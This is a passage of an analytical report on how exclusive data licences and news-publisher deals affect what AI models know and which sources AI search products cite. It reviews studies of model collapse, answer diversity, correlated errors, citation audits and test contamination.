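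2. They took about 800,000 tokens from Wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and split them at random into equal parts, one for each copy. A single model trained on all 800,000 tokens, while each of 16 models trained on 50,000.
3. They gave each model passages of 128 tokens from its own part and had it write a continuation of the same length for each.
4. They pooled and shuffled the continuations from all the models, dealt them out equally, and trained each model on its share.
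5. They repeated the writing, pooling and training until each model had been through ten rounds, including the first on human text. After every round, they measured each model's perplexity on separate Wikipedia text and averaged the results for the group.

The single model did best in the first round, when it had the most human text to learn from, but then deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 began with poor scores and improved. The group of four had the lowest average perplexity over all ten rounds, both with OPT-125M and with the similarly small GPT-2. When Hodel and West extended the OPT experiment to 20 rounds, the number of models that worked best kept rising.

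Hodel and West propose two reasons for the result. A model can learn something new from another model's text, whereas its own output mostly repeats what it has already learned. Each model in a large group also trains on less machine-written text, so flawed text does it less harm. After further tests, they concluded that the smaller amount of text could not explain the whole result.

The result held up under several variations:

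- With 350 million weights, the best number of models over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16, because a larger single model collapsed more severely.
- Replacing 10% of the machine-written text with original Wikipedia text in each round helped the single model most and narrowed the differences, but barely changed the best number.
- Adding randomness to the models' choice of words also had little effect on the best number. A moderate amount helped the single model slightly, and a large amount did serious harm to the group of 16.

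Hodel and West think the benefit may persist in commercial systems. That is possible, but their largest models are thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones. Commercial developers can also keep training on the human text they have already collected, so a corpus that is 90% machine-written is a harsh test.

### From random parts to exclusive archives

This experiment differs from exclusive ownership in important ways, so its result is not an argument for exclusive licences, even though dividing the data among models eventually worked better than giving all of it to one.

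A random sixteenth of Wikipedia still contains some history, chemistry and sport, so each model gets a smaller sample of the same subjects. But real data owners hold whole subjects, so a developer without a legal publisher's archive may have almost nothing on some areas of law.

One of Hodel and West's additional experiments comes closer. They trained one model on Wikitext2 and another on Penn Treebank, a different collection of text, and compared them with a single model trained on both. The two specialised models did better from the first round, but Hodel and West tested each one only on its own kind of text. Exclusivity hurts people who ask a model about an archive it wasn't trained on, and the experiment didn't test that case.

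Another difference is that after the first round, every model learned from text that all the others had written, so whatever one model took from its part of the data could spread to the rest. An exclusive licence is meant to prevent this, though some still spreads because people publish AI-written text on the open web and other developers collect it. If the benefit depends on models learning from one another, the result supports varied models that exchange their output more than it supports closed archives.

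All the models also began as copies of the same trained model. This reasonably represents developers who all train on the open web and differ only in their private data, but it means the split affected only a small amount of training, added to a large amount the models had in common.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of facts, because a model can lose the one fact a reader wants with almost no change in its score. Suppose a model gives every correct token in a 1,000-token article a probability of 1/20, and one of those tokens is the name of the person who won a court case. If the model loses that fact and the name's probability falls a hundredfold, to 1/2,000, perplexity rises only from 20 to about 20.1.

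The group's score is the average of its members' scores, so it is closest to a measure of a typical model's coverage. It does not measure joint coverage or overlap.

Hodel and West also gave every model equal weight. Their measure of diversity, borrowed from ecology, is

D = exp(−Σ wₘ ln wₘ)

where wₘ is the weight of model m. Four equal models give D = 4. If the weights were market shares, and one model had 70% of users while three had 10% each, D would be about 2.6. The experiments do not test whether such a lopsided group would resist collapse as well as an equal one.

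### An experiment that would fit the question better

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) divided a corpus by subject. They trained a model on public web text and set aside seven collections to stand in for closed archives: news, Reddit posts, academic papers, code, creative writing, educational text and mathematics. They trained a separate module for each collection alongside the public model, without mixing the data, and then joined the modules into one system. Removing a module removes its data, so a developer could in principle withdraw an archive when a training licence ends.

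The joined system's average score across 31 tasks was 41% higher than the public model's, in relative terms. It gained most on tasks related to the closed collections. This is evidence that the collections are valuable together, but the joined system also has many more weights than the public model, which may account for some of the gain. The joined system also represents a world in which one developer can use every archive. A study of exclusivity would have to keep Shi and colleagues' modules separate, with one archive per model.

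A better experiment would start with a shared public corpus and three archives, each on a different subject. Researchers would train five models: one on the public corpus alone, three on the corpus plus a different archive each, and one on the corpus plus all three archives. All five would have the same number of weights and train on the same number of tokens, with extra public text filling any gap. These are the first three arrangements in the earlier 100-fact example, but researchers would measure what the models learn instead of assuming it.

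The test would cover specific facts from each archive, sorted by how often they appear in the public corpus. Researchers could also plant invented facts in the archives, such as a fictional court ruling, to be certain no other source contained them. They could then calculate coverage, overlap and joint coverage directly. Training several models on identical data would show how much two models differ by chance. Researchers could also test each model with and without a search tool. A later stage could add Hodel and West's rounds of retraining, pooling output in one version and keeping it separate in another.

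The models would have to be large enough to learn rare facts, or the test would have the same problem as the New York Times questions. Training each of the five models three times would make 15 models. De la Rosa and colleagues trained 17 models with 7 billion weights in about 270,000 hours of processor time, so a national research programme could run the experiment. Adding the archives late in training, as Fan and colleagues did with the medical sites, would take even less processor time.

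## Tests of what deployed models know and say

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence comes from models already in use. Researchers can ask models from several developers the same questions and compare the answers. This shows how much the models differ but not why, because developers also use different training methods and build models of different sizes.

### Counting claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues counted how many distinct claims a model makes about a topic. They tested 27 systems from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, with release dates from late 2022 to 2025. Thirty of their 155 topics were general, such as democracy and plastic waste. The rest were people and events from 12 countries, such as Diego Maradona and the Soweto uprising. They gave every system the same 200 requests on each topic, for example to write an essay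 about it, both with and without passages from a web search. This produced 1.7 million answers, which they processed in three steps:

1. They had Llama 3.1 70B split the answers into separate claims, three sentences at a time, which gave 70 million claims.
2. They grouped claims that mean the same thing. Software found the six most similar claims to each new one, and a small language model judged whether the two sentences implied each other. "Napoleon died in 1821" and "Napoleon's death came in 1821" would go into one group.
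3. They calculated pᵢ, the share of a model's claims that fell into each group, and combined the shares into a single score, D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Hodel and West applied this formula to groups of models. Here, ten equally common claims give D = 10, and the score falls if a few claims dominate.

A model with varied output needs a larger sample before its rare claims turn up, so samples of equal size would understate its lead. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how complete each sample was. If a sample has n claims, with f₁ groups that contain one claim and f₂ groups that contain two, its completeness is

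V = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

In a sample of 1,000 claims with 100 groups of one and 50 groups of two, V is about 0.90, so roughly one in ten further claims would be new. The researchers then cut down the more complete samples until every model's sample was only as complete as the least complete one.

D rose over time at most model sizes in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 averaged 2,621, more than five times GPT-4o's average, but the top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110. A person would find more distinct claims by reading those pages than by sending GPT-5 all 200 requests.

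Giving a model passages from a web search raised its D by about 657, from a base of about 940. Retrieval from a private archive might broaden answers in the same way, but only for developers with access to the archive.

Larger models scored lower. Compared with medium-sized models, those with up to 8 billion weights scored about 219 higher and those with 27 billion or more about 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material. Another possible explanation is that small models make more mistakes. The method does not check whether a claim is true, so an invented date adds as much to D as a real one. OpenAI does not disclose the sizes of its models, so the finding can only be based on the other three families and excludes GPT-5, the most diverse model.

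The researchers also found that about 14% of the ungrouped claims they checked belonged in an existing group. These errors inflate D, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the totals.

### Local topics and English sources

Web search helped most on topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China, and on general topics. Across countries, the benefit rose with the diversity of the search results (correlation 0.73). The researchers searched from the United States, so the results may have left out local pages about other countries.

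They also had the models answer without search and compared the answers with the English and local-language editions of Wikipedia for eight countries. For five countries, the answers reflected significantly more of the English edition than of the local one. They did not reflect significantly more of the local edition for any country. All the requests were in English, so the results describe what an English speaker would get.

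A model's answers also depend on the language of the question. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (2025) reports limited overlap between the same model's answers in Swedish and in English. A developer could therefore train a model on a licensed Swedish archive and still find that it gives few of the archive's facts in response to questions in English.

### The same few names

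Kirsten and colleagues got a much less encouraging result from ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. They requested short texts, such as articles, poems and stories, about a well-known member of one of six professions, and sent each request 100 times. All 100 of Llama 4's articles on a well-known physicist were about Stephen Hawking. Depending on the model, ten answers to the same request named an average of 1.9 to 4 different valid people.

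Together, the ten models named only 70 of the 1,077 physicists on Wikipedia's list, 121 of 4,983 composers and 77 of 316 women philosophers. These shares, between 2% and 24%, make the models look narrower than they are, because the requests asked for *well-known* people and few of the 4,983 composers are well known. The wording of the requests does less to explain why no model named Hans Zimmer or John Williams, who are both famous.

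The results also allow a rough comparison of older and newer models from the same developer:

| Developer | Older model | People named in ten answers | Newer model | People named in ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2.5 | GPT-5.2 | 2.2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.9 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | Llama 4 Scout | 2.0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 3B | 4.0 | Qwen 3 4B | 2.8 |
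| Mistral AI | Mistral 7B | 2.9 | Ministral 3 8B | 3.2 |

The newer model named fewer people in four of the five pairs, but the differences for OpenAI and Mistral AI are small enough to be due to chance, and the models in some pairs also differ in size. Diversity mostly fell on this test, whereas Wright and colleagues found that it rose.

Both results can be right because the studies counted different things. If a model wrote ten essays about Einstein, each with 50 facts that the others left out, Wright and colleagues would count 500 claims, and Kirsten and colleagues would count one physicist. Wright and colleagues also chose the topics themselves and varied the wording of their requests, while Kirsten and colleagues let the model choose the person and repeated each request exactly. A newer model could easily write a fuller essay on any given person and still pick the same person more often.

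### What a model leaves out but knows

A model may have learned a great deal about a physicist it never mentions. Kirsten and colleagues tested this latent diversity by excluding everyone a model had already named. Gemini 3, which had named the fewest people by default, then produced the most, averaging 88 valid names in 100 attempts. Qwen 2.5 produced only 26, and 71% of the names it gave were invalid.

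Open-ended questions are a poor way to detect the effects of exclusive data, since fine-tuning alone can change which answers a model tends to give. For example, when asked to prove Fermat's little theorem, Google's models consistently used induction, while OpenAI's mostly used a theorem of Euler's. Both proofs have been in textbooks for generations, so exclusive data is unlikely to explain the difference.

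The experiment also gives a hint about when a second model is worth consulting. Across 36 requests with ten answers each, a single model named an average of 54 different people, so two models with no names in common would name about 108. When the researchers instead asked one model for a different person after each answer, it named an average of 136. For someone who wants more examples, follow-up questions may well help more than a second subscription, though they can't supply a fact the first model never learned.

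### Shared mistakes

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. Their mistakes are more informative. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at the questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. They used existing results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice exams:

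| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Someone who checks one model's answer against another's would therefore see no disagreement on about 60 of every 100 Helm questions that both models get wrong.

More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, agreement on wrong answers was about 5.5 points higher, compared with 2.2 points higher when the models shared a developer. In the Hugging Face results, a shared developer was associated with the larger increase, 6.6 points compared with 1.4 for accuracy.

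Models from the same company can draw on the same private data, and they often share training methods and engineers as well. If sharing a developer adds only 2 to 7 points, private data alone probably adds less, at least on exam questions.

Public information about where models come from is also incomplete. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

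The random baseline makes the similarity look somewhat greater than it is. Exam writers design some wrong options to be tempting, and people who get a question wrong also tend to pick those. An error in the answer key would also inflate the similarity, because two models that both gave the right answer would count as sharing a mistake. Tempting options or answer key errors might also explain part of the link between similarity and accuracy, since the questions that very good models still miss are more likely to be misleading or wrongly marked.

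A similar problem affects a study of forecasts. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Since every model faces the same outcome, the errors move together even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose that half the events happen and two programs pick their forecasts at random between 0 and 1. The variance of the outcome is 1/4 and the variance of each forecast is 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

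(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

The models may well have similar blind spots, but a correlation near 0.75 is weak evidence of it.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as one for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Each model answered each request 50 times. Software then turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists to score how similar the answers were. Two answers with the same wording score 1.

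The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese developer, and GPT-4o, from an American one, scored 0.81 and used several identical phrases when writing an advertisement for phone cases. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and training on text from other models as possible causes.

Whether these scores are high depends on the comparison. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, comparing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median score for these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. The least similar pairs of models in the original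 study scored 0.71, so their answers were about as similar as answers that express different ideas usually are.

Some repetition remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs that Jiang and colleagues drew from the same model. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the metaphors for time directly, they found a river in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 recent models and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study.

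But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody has measured how often they still do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use the responses because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average. That is closer to the one model expected if every model had its own distinct style than to the roughly 22 that Schaeffer and colleagues calculated for interchangeable models.

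A bigger weakness for studying the effects of exclusive data is that factual differences barely affect this kind of similarity score. Two models could name different winners of the same court case and still look almost identical. Wright and colleagues found that a sentence calling Claude Shannon the father of information theory and a sentence denying it had a similarity of 0.94. When they applied the measure to their own 1.7 million answers, the effects of model size and retrieval disappeared, along with most of the rise over time.

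### Three encyclopedias

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) tested factual knowledge and found far less in common between models. GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote an encyclopedia from memory, starting with an article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. Each model marked the terms in that article that deserved their own articles, wrote those, and repeated the process. After about 120,000 articles per model, only 7.3% of all the subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias.

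That percentage is the common subjects' share of all the subjects in any of the three encyclopedias. The 20,417 common subjects make up a larger share of each encyclopedia, about 17%. When the researchers confined the models to one topic, such as ancient Babylon or the US civil rights movement, the average overlap between two models was 0.17 to 0.22. At an overlap of 0.2, two lists of 100 subjects have about 33 in common.

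Few of these differences seem to come from models making things up. Wikipedia had articles on 71% to 72% of the subjects sampled from each of the three encyclopedias. For every model, at least 94% of the claims about those subjects that Wikipedia could confirm or refute were correct.

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the models really do differ in what they know. They rely on *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), which found that the choice of model affects what researchers extract more than the starting subject does, which has little effect. But the same paper found that repeated runs of one model were only moderately similar in meaning, and even less similar in wording. Some of the difference between the three encyclopedias may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

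The larger problem is that the experiment records only the subjects each model chose, when it could have written about others. If one model's article on Bush links to a colleague and another's links to a laboratory, the two encyclopedias soon cover different subjects. They also stop at an arbitrary point. GPT-5-mini eventually wrote about a million articles, and many subjects missing from its first 120,000 may have appeared later. Saeed and Razniewski could resolve much of this uncertainty by asking the other two models about subjects that only one chose.

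### Licensed content

The shared mistakes suggest that what developers have in common still affects their models more than what any one developer has exclusively. They train on much of the same open web and use similar methods to turn a raw model into an assistant. One reason to expect exclusive data to matter less is that removing sites that refuse crawlers hardly changed general-knowledge scores in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. Licensing may even make models more similar, because most owners can sell the same archive to several developers.

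None of these tests is well suited to detecting the effects of an exclusive archive, because exam questions and metaphors about time draw on material that appears on thousands of web pages.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of licensed content on a deployed model. The Swedish publisher's experiment comes fairly close, because Borggren and colleagues knew exactly which articles they had added. But Mistral AI has not disclosed what the original model was trained on, so the researchers could not tell how much of the archive, or of their own test, was already in its training data. The separate *Diagnostic Benchmark* for Swedish facts shows that differences are likely to appear in knowledge of people who are little known internationally, such as television presenters and actors. Further training on Swedish text mainly added knowledge of these people.

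Researchers could look for such an effect from outside by comparing two models and two newspapers, one that a developer has licensed for training and a similar one that nobody has. They would turn search off and ask only about facts that appeared in one newspaper and nowhere else. The results might look like this:

| | Facts from the licensed newspaper | Facts from the unlicensed newspaper |
|---|---|---|
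| Model whose developer has the licence | 48% correct | 40% correct |
| Model whose developer does not | 42% correct | 39% correct |

The licensed model does 8 points better on the licensed newspaper than on the other one. The second model, which has no licence, also does 3 points better on it, so that newspaper's facts are probably a little easier. The remaining 5 points are the estimated effect of the licence. A single pair of models could produce such a gap by chance, so the researchers would need to test several models and newspapers.

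The test could still miss a real effect. If both developers had copied the newspaper's website years before the contract, both models might know its older articles equally well. Developers also rarely disclose which licensed archives they used to train each model, so a low score might only mean that the developer had not used the archive yet.

Many recent deals cover live access, and a test with search off cannot detect what this access adds. Differences between products are much easier to see with search on. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), each of six models drew on a noticeably different set of news sites.

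## Which sources AI answers draw on, and whether deals change them

A deal for live access should affect a model's answers sooner than a training licence would, because a search tool can use a new source as soon as it gains access. OpenAI told Digiday that it has a "direct feed" of its partners' content, which ChatGPT uses to show summaries, quotations and links (*What The Washington Post's deal with OpenAI says about the future*).

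Researchers usually look for the effects of such deals by counting citations, the links an AI product displays with its answer. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cautions that citations are an incomplete record of what the product retrieved, since it may visit pages it never cites.

### The Guardian and the BBC

In October and November 2025 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI products and analysed more than 2,500 links. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) gives the share of answers that cited each outlet. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) adds each outlet's share of the links to news publishers.

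| Product | Most-cited outlet | Its share of news links | Answers that cited the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% | 0% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |

ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of its answers, and Gemini cited it in 53%. The Guardian has a licensing deal with OpenAI, but the deal does not cover Gemini, which is a Google product, so it may not be the reason ChatGPT cites the Guardian so often. The Sun's owner, News Corp, has also licensed its newspapers to OpenAI, yet only 1% of ChatGPT's answers cited the Sun.

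The evidence about blocking is much stronger. The BBC tells AI crawlers not to access its site. At the time, a publisher could keep its pages out of Gemini without affecting its place in Google Search, but could not do the same for AI Overviews. The BBC appeared in none of Gemini's answers and in more than half of the AI Overviews. Google runs both products, so neither the BBC's quality nor gaps in Google's index can easily explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because Google produced an overview for only 61 of the 100 queries.

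OpenAI says it respects the BBC's choice, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. Perplexity cited the BBC despite the block. It told critics that it uses outside companies' crawlers and has changed its contracts so that those crawlers also follow publishers' instructions.

An AI model that loses access to a news source may still be able to answer questions about what it reported. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun and colleagues wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages from BBC articles published the same day. They put the questions to six models with web search over two weeks in February 2026. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and still answered 90.4% correctly. GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of answers and scored 85.0%. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% and scored 95.0%.

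Other outlets evidently carried most of the same facts. The BBC's articles may explain some of Grok's lead of 5 to 10 points, but the products also have different search systems. The multiple-choice format raises all of their scores, since models still scored 51% to 61% with search switched off. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options for one day's questions, scores fell by 16 to 17 points on average.

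### Partners that the products failed to identify

Access to an article is no use if the search tool can't find it. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a February 2025 test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which Google returned the original in the first three results. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong overall, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

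The tools were not reliably better at identifying excerpts from publishers with licensing deals. They identified excerpts from Time, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, more accurately than those from most other publishers. But ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner also had a deal with OpenAI. The free version of Perplexity identified all ten paywalled excerpts from National Geographic, which had no deal with Perplexity and blocked its crawler. Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered, even though no publisher in the test blocked it.

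The error rates are now out of date, given how well later models did on the BBC questions. The gap between Time and the Chronicle is also only a rough guide, because the test used ten excerpts per publisher and tried each one once. The finding that chatbots sometimes cite copies of articles is more durable. ChatGPT cited a USA Today article on Yahoo News although USA Today blocked its crawler, and Perplexity Pro cited copies of Texas Tribune articles in three of ten cases despite a partnership with the Tribune. These citations are counted for the site hosting the copy, such as Yahoo, so citation counts can understate what both blocked and licensed newsrooms contribute.

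### How far the products differ

The largest academic audit of news citations, *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025), analysed about 24,000 conversations from a website where users ask a question and compare answers from two AI search models. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news outlets.

| Share of each company's news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
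|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited outlet | Reuters, 22.8% | Indiatimes, 4.3% | BBC, 3.2% |
| Top 20 outlets together | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Associated Press | 12.2% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Yang also scored each pair of models on how similarly they divide their citations among outlets, with 1 meaning identical proportions. Pairs from the same company scored 0.82 to 0.99, and pairs from different companies scored 0.11 to 0.58. Switching from an OpenAI model to a Google model will therefore change the mix of outlets a user sees much more than switching between two OpenAI models.

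Deals don't explain these differences well. AP had agreements with both OpenAI and Google by then, but its share was six times as high at OpenAI as at Google. Time accounted for 3.9% of OpenAI's news citations but was not in Perplexity's top 20, where the lowest share was 0.8%. Either OpenAI uses its agreements differently or its search system favours these outlets for other reasons.

Some differences between products depend heavily on the questions asked, so any ranking of products by the breadth of their sources should state those questions. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos sent 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to four products, and ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per answer to Gemini's 7.3. In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), ChatGPT cited 2.0 pages per answer, mostly from brands' own websites, while Gemini cited 10.1 and Perplexity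 cited nothing in 96% of its answers.

### Separating a deal from an outlet's size

AI companies tend to sign deals with large, well-known publishers, which search tools would cite often anyway. BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* found that OpenAI's partners received 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations. But seven of the ten news sites cited most across the whole study were OpenAI partners, so the figure may mostly reflect the partners' size.

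*What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026), which covers two million citations, shows that comparisons between websites can be misleading. Across all websites, features such as question-and-answer blocks seem to attract citations. The effect disappears when pages on the same site are compared, because big brands both use these features and get cited more. To test a deal in the same way, researchers have to hold the publisher constant and compare different AI products or dates.

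Germany offers a good comparison between AI products. In December 2023 OpenAI signed a deal with Axel Springer, the owner of Welt and Bild, that lets ChatGPT summarise even paywalled articles, according to Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* (2023). The think tank Agora later gave five AI systems 675 prompts about current affairs and collected 4,811 citations. Fink & Fuchs' *The New Gatekeepers*, a public relations agency's account of the results, reports that ChatGPT cited Welt.de more often than the other nine outlets in its top ten combined, while the other four systems all favoured public broadcasters. Welt's size and fame are the same for every system, so they cannot explain why only ChatGPT favours it. Its paywall might, if the deal gives ChatGPT access that the other systems lack, but the deal would then still be responsible.

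In *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues compared ChatGPT's website with its API, which other companies' software uses to send questions to the model. They collected more than 24,000 answers over five weeks. According to The Decoder, Welt and Bild made up about 13% of the references on the website and 2% through the API.

Not all of that gap comes from the deal, because the website also cited public broadcasters more than the API did (34.6% of sources against 12.2%). If Welt and Bild's share had grown by the same factor of about 2.8, it would have gone from 2% to under 6%, leaving roughly 7 points that the deal might explain. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found a similar tilt in product recommendations, where ChatGPT's website relied mainly on editorial and review sites and its API shifted towards manufacturers. The 7-point estimate is therefore crude,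 but a general preference for established media doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

A much larger commercial dataset shows the same pattern. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) matched 129.3 million citations from June 2026 with 91 deals. On ChatGPT, cited pages from OpenAI partners received an average of 10.2 citations each, 48% more than the 6.9 for pages from unlicensed news publishers. Publishers that had signed only with OpenAI received 112% more than unlicensed ones on ChatGPT and 45% more on other products. After allowing for these publishers' general popularity, their advantage on ChatGPT is about 46% (2.12 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 1.46). Google and Perplexity gave their own partners no clear advantage.

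OtterlyAI and PressRanger, which sell services to companies that want AI products to mention them, describe the result as an association rather than proof of cause. The averages also leave out uncited pages, so they can't show whether a deal brings more of a publisher's archive into use. Only 5.1% of the citations to licensed publishers went to dated news articles, while 58.8% went to best-of lists, buying guides and product reviews. A deal may therefore influence ChatGPT's product recommendations more than its answers about news.

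Deals can also make a publisher more prominent in AI answers. Buttle (2025), in *Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate*, reports that ChatGPT shows some partners' articles in large feature boxes, and that users click through to OpenAI's partners almost seven times as often as to other publishers. Larger boxes can bring a publisher more readers without adding any facts to the answer.

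No published study appears to track the same outlets before and after a deal. Such a study would also need to track unlicensed outlets on the same product and the licensed outlet on other products, because companies often change their search systems without notice. For example, OtterlyAI and PressRanger mention a change in ChatGPT's citations on 8 August 2026, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a deal signed that week. The Telegraph, which appeared in 4% of ChatGPT's answers in IPPR's sample, might provide a test because Axel Springer has since bought it. If OpenAI's licence with Axel Springer comes to cover the Telegraph, researchers could check whether the paper appears more often in ChatGPT's answers but not in those of other products.

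### Politics, languages and local news

In IPPR's sample, ChatGPT cited the left-leaning Guardian far more than any of Britain's right-leaning outlets. The Telegraph appeared in 4% of answers, GB News in 3%, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none. Right-leaning outlets also received very few citations in the audit by Yang, who classified outlets by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared them more on Twitter. Deals are unlikely to be the main cause, because all three AI companies' systems showed this lean and audits of ordinary search engines had already found a similar one.

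In Germany, OpenAI's deal seems to favour two conservative titles, but The Decoder reports that the outlets ChatGPT cited were, on average, close to the political centre of the German population. The direction of any bias from licensing will depend on which publishers sign deals. All these figures classify outlets rather than answers, and some answers have no obvious politics, such as a summary of a Guardian match report.

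English-language publications receive 88.7% of the citations to licensed publishers, according to OtterlyAI and PressRanger, but the clearest measured harm to other languages comes from search. Suzgun and colleagues found that accuracy was 79% on Hindi questions and 89% to 91% in the other five languages. In answers to Hindi questions, models cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. One BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but models found English sources that gave 10% to 12% and answered from those. Part of the accuracy gap arises because BBC Hindi publishes more local stories, which models do worse on in every language.

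When *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) tested four companies' models, no Canadian news organisation had a licence comparable to the American and British ones. With search off, the models named a Canadian outlet as the source of a claim 761 times. CBC News accounted for 238 of these mentions (31%), the Toronto Star for 10 and the Montreal Gazette for one. Grok produced 95% of the mentions, so the figures mostly describe one company's models, but they still show that a few national outlets can dominate without any licence.

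Paywalls made little difference. With search on, the models' answers covered some of an article's distinctive reporting for 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones. They could usually cover the paywalled articles because another outlet had a free version. Bridgman and Owen drew these articles from seven well-known outlets, so paywalls may matter more for local reporting that no other outlet repeats.

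AI answers often cite specialist publications, despite their lack of licensing deals. OtterlyAI and PressRanger found that niche and trade media received 75.8% of news citations across 16 American industries, and that most of those citations went to publishers without deals.

### Consulting more than one product

A user who worries about missing sources can ask a second product. In Agora's German test, the five systems cited 554 websites between them, but no single system cited even half of those. Google AI Overviews cited the most, with 258 (47%), while ChatGPT cited 120 and Perplexity 117.

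The answers differ much less in their topics than in the websites they use. The Decoder's *AI chatbots use different sources than Google search* describes another study by Kirsten and colleagues, in which the AI tool with the narrowest answers still covered 71% of all the topics the search tools found. Adding every other tool would therefore give its user at most about 40% more topics. The choice of second product also matters, since someone who switched from ChatGPT to Gemini in IPPR's test would still have found the Guardian as the top source and the BBC missing.

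Asking one product for a wider range of sources is easier but riskier. The Decoder reports that making such requests on ChatGPT's website nearly doubled the number of source sites, but some of the added sites were propaganda outlets or did not exist.

Citation audits count links, so they cannot show how many users compare products. Users who do compare them might not notice a difference in sources. Yang found that in 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, people tended to choose the longer answer, and neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets had a detectable effect on their choice. A difference would be even harder to notice for users who see only one answer. When Bridgman and Owen asked ordinary questions about the news, no company's model named the original outlet in more than 16% of its answers, so most readers would have to open the links to learn whose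 reporting they had read.

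## Who owns the tests: private data and independent evaluation

Researchers find out what models know by giving them tests, and private data can make the results misleading. Outside evaluators who can't search a training corpus can't rule out contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the corpus. If one developer owns or can see the test data, it can prepare in ways its rivals can't.

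### How leaked questions raise a score

Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can truly solve 50 of them. Its training corpus included 20 of the questions with their answers, and it has memorised them all. If those 20 are a typical mix, the model would have solved 10 of them anyway. The leak adds the other 10, so its expected score is 60. More generally, a model that truly solves a share s of the questions and has memorised a share l should score

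s + l(1 − s).

Weak models gain the most from a leak. With the same 20 questions leaked, a model that could solve 20 without the leak should score 36, while one that could solve 90 should score 92. A leak therefore makes models look more alike than they are if it reaches every developer, and can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one if it reaches only one.

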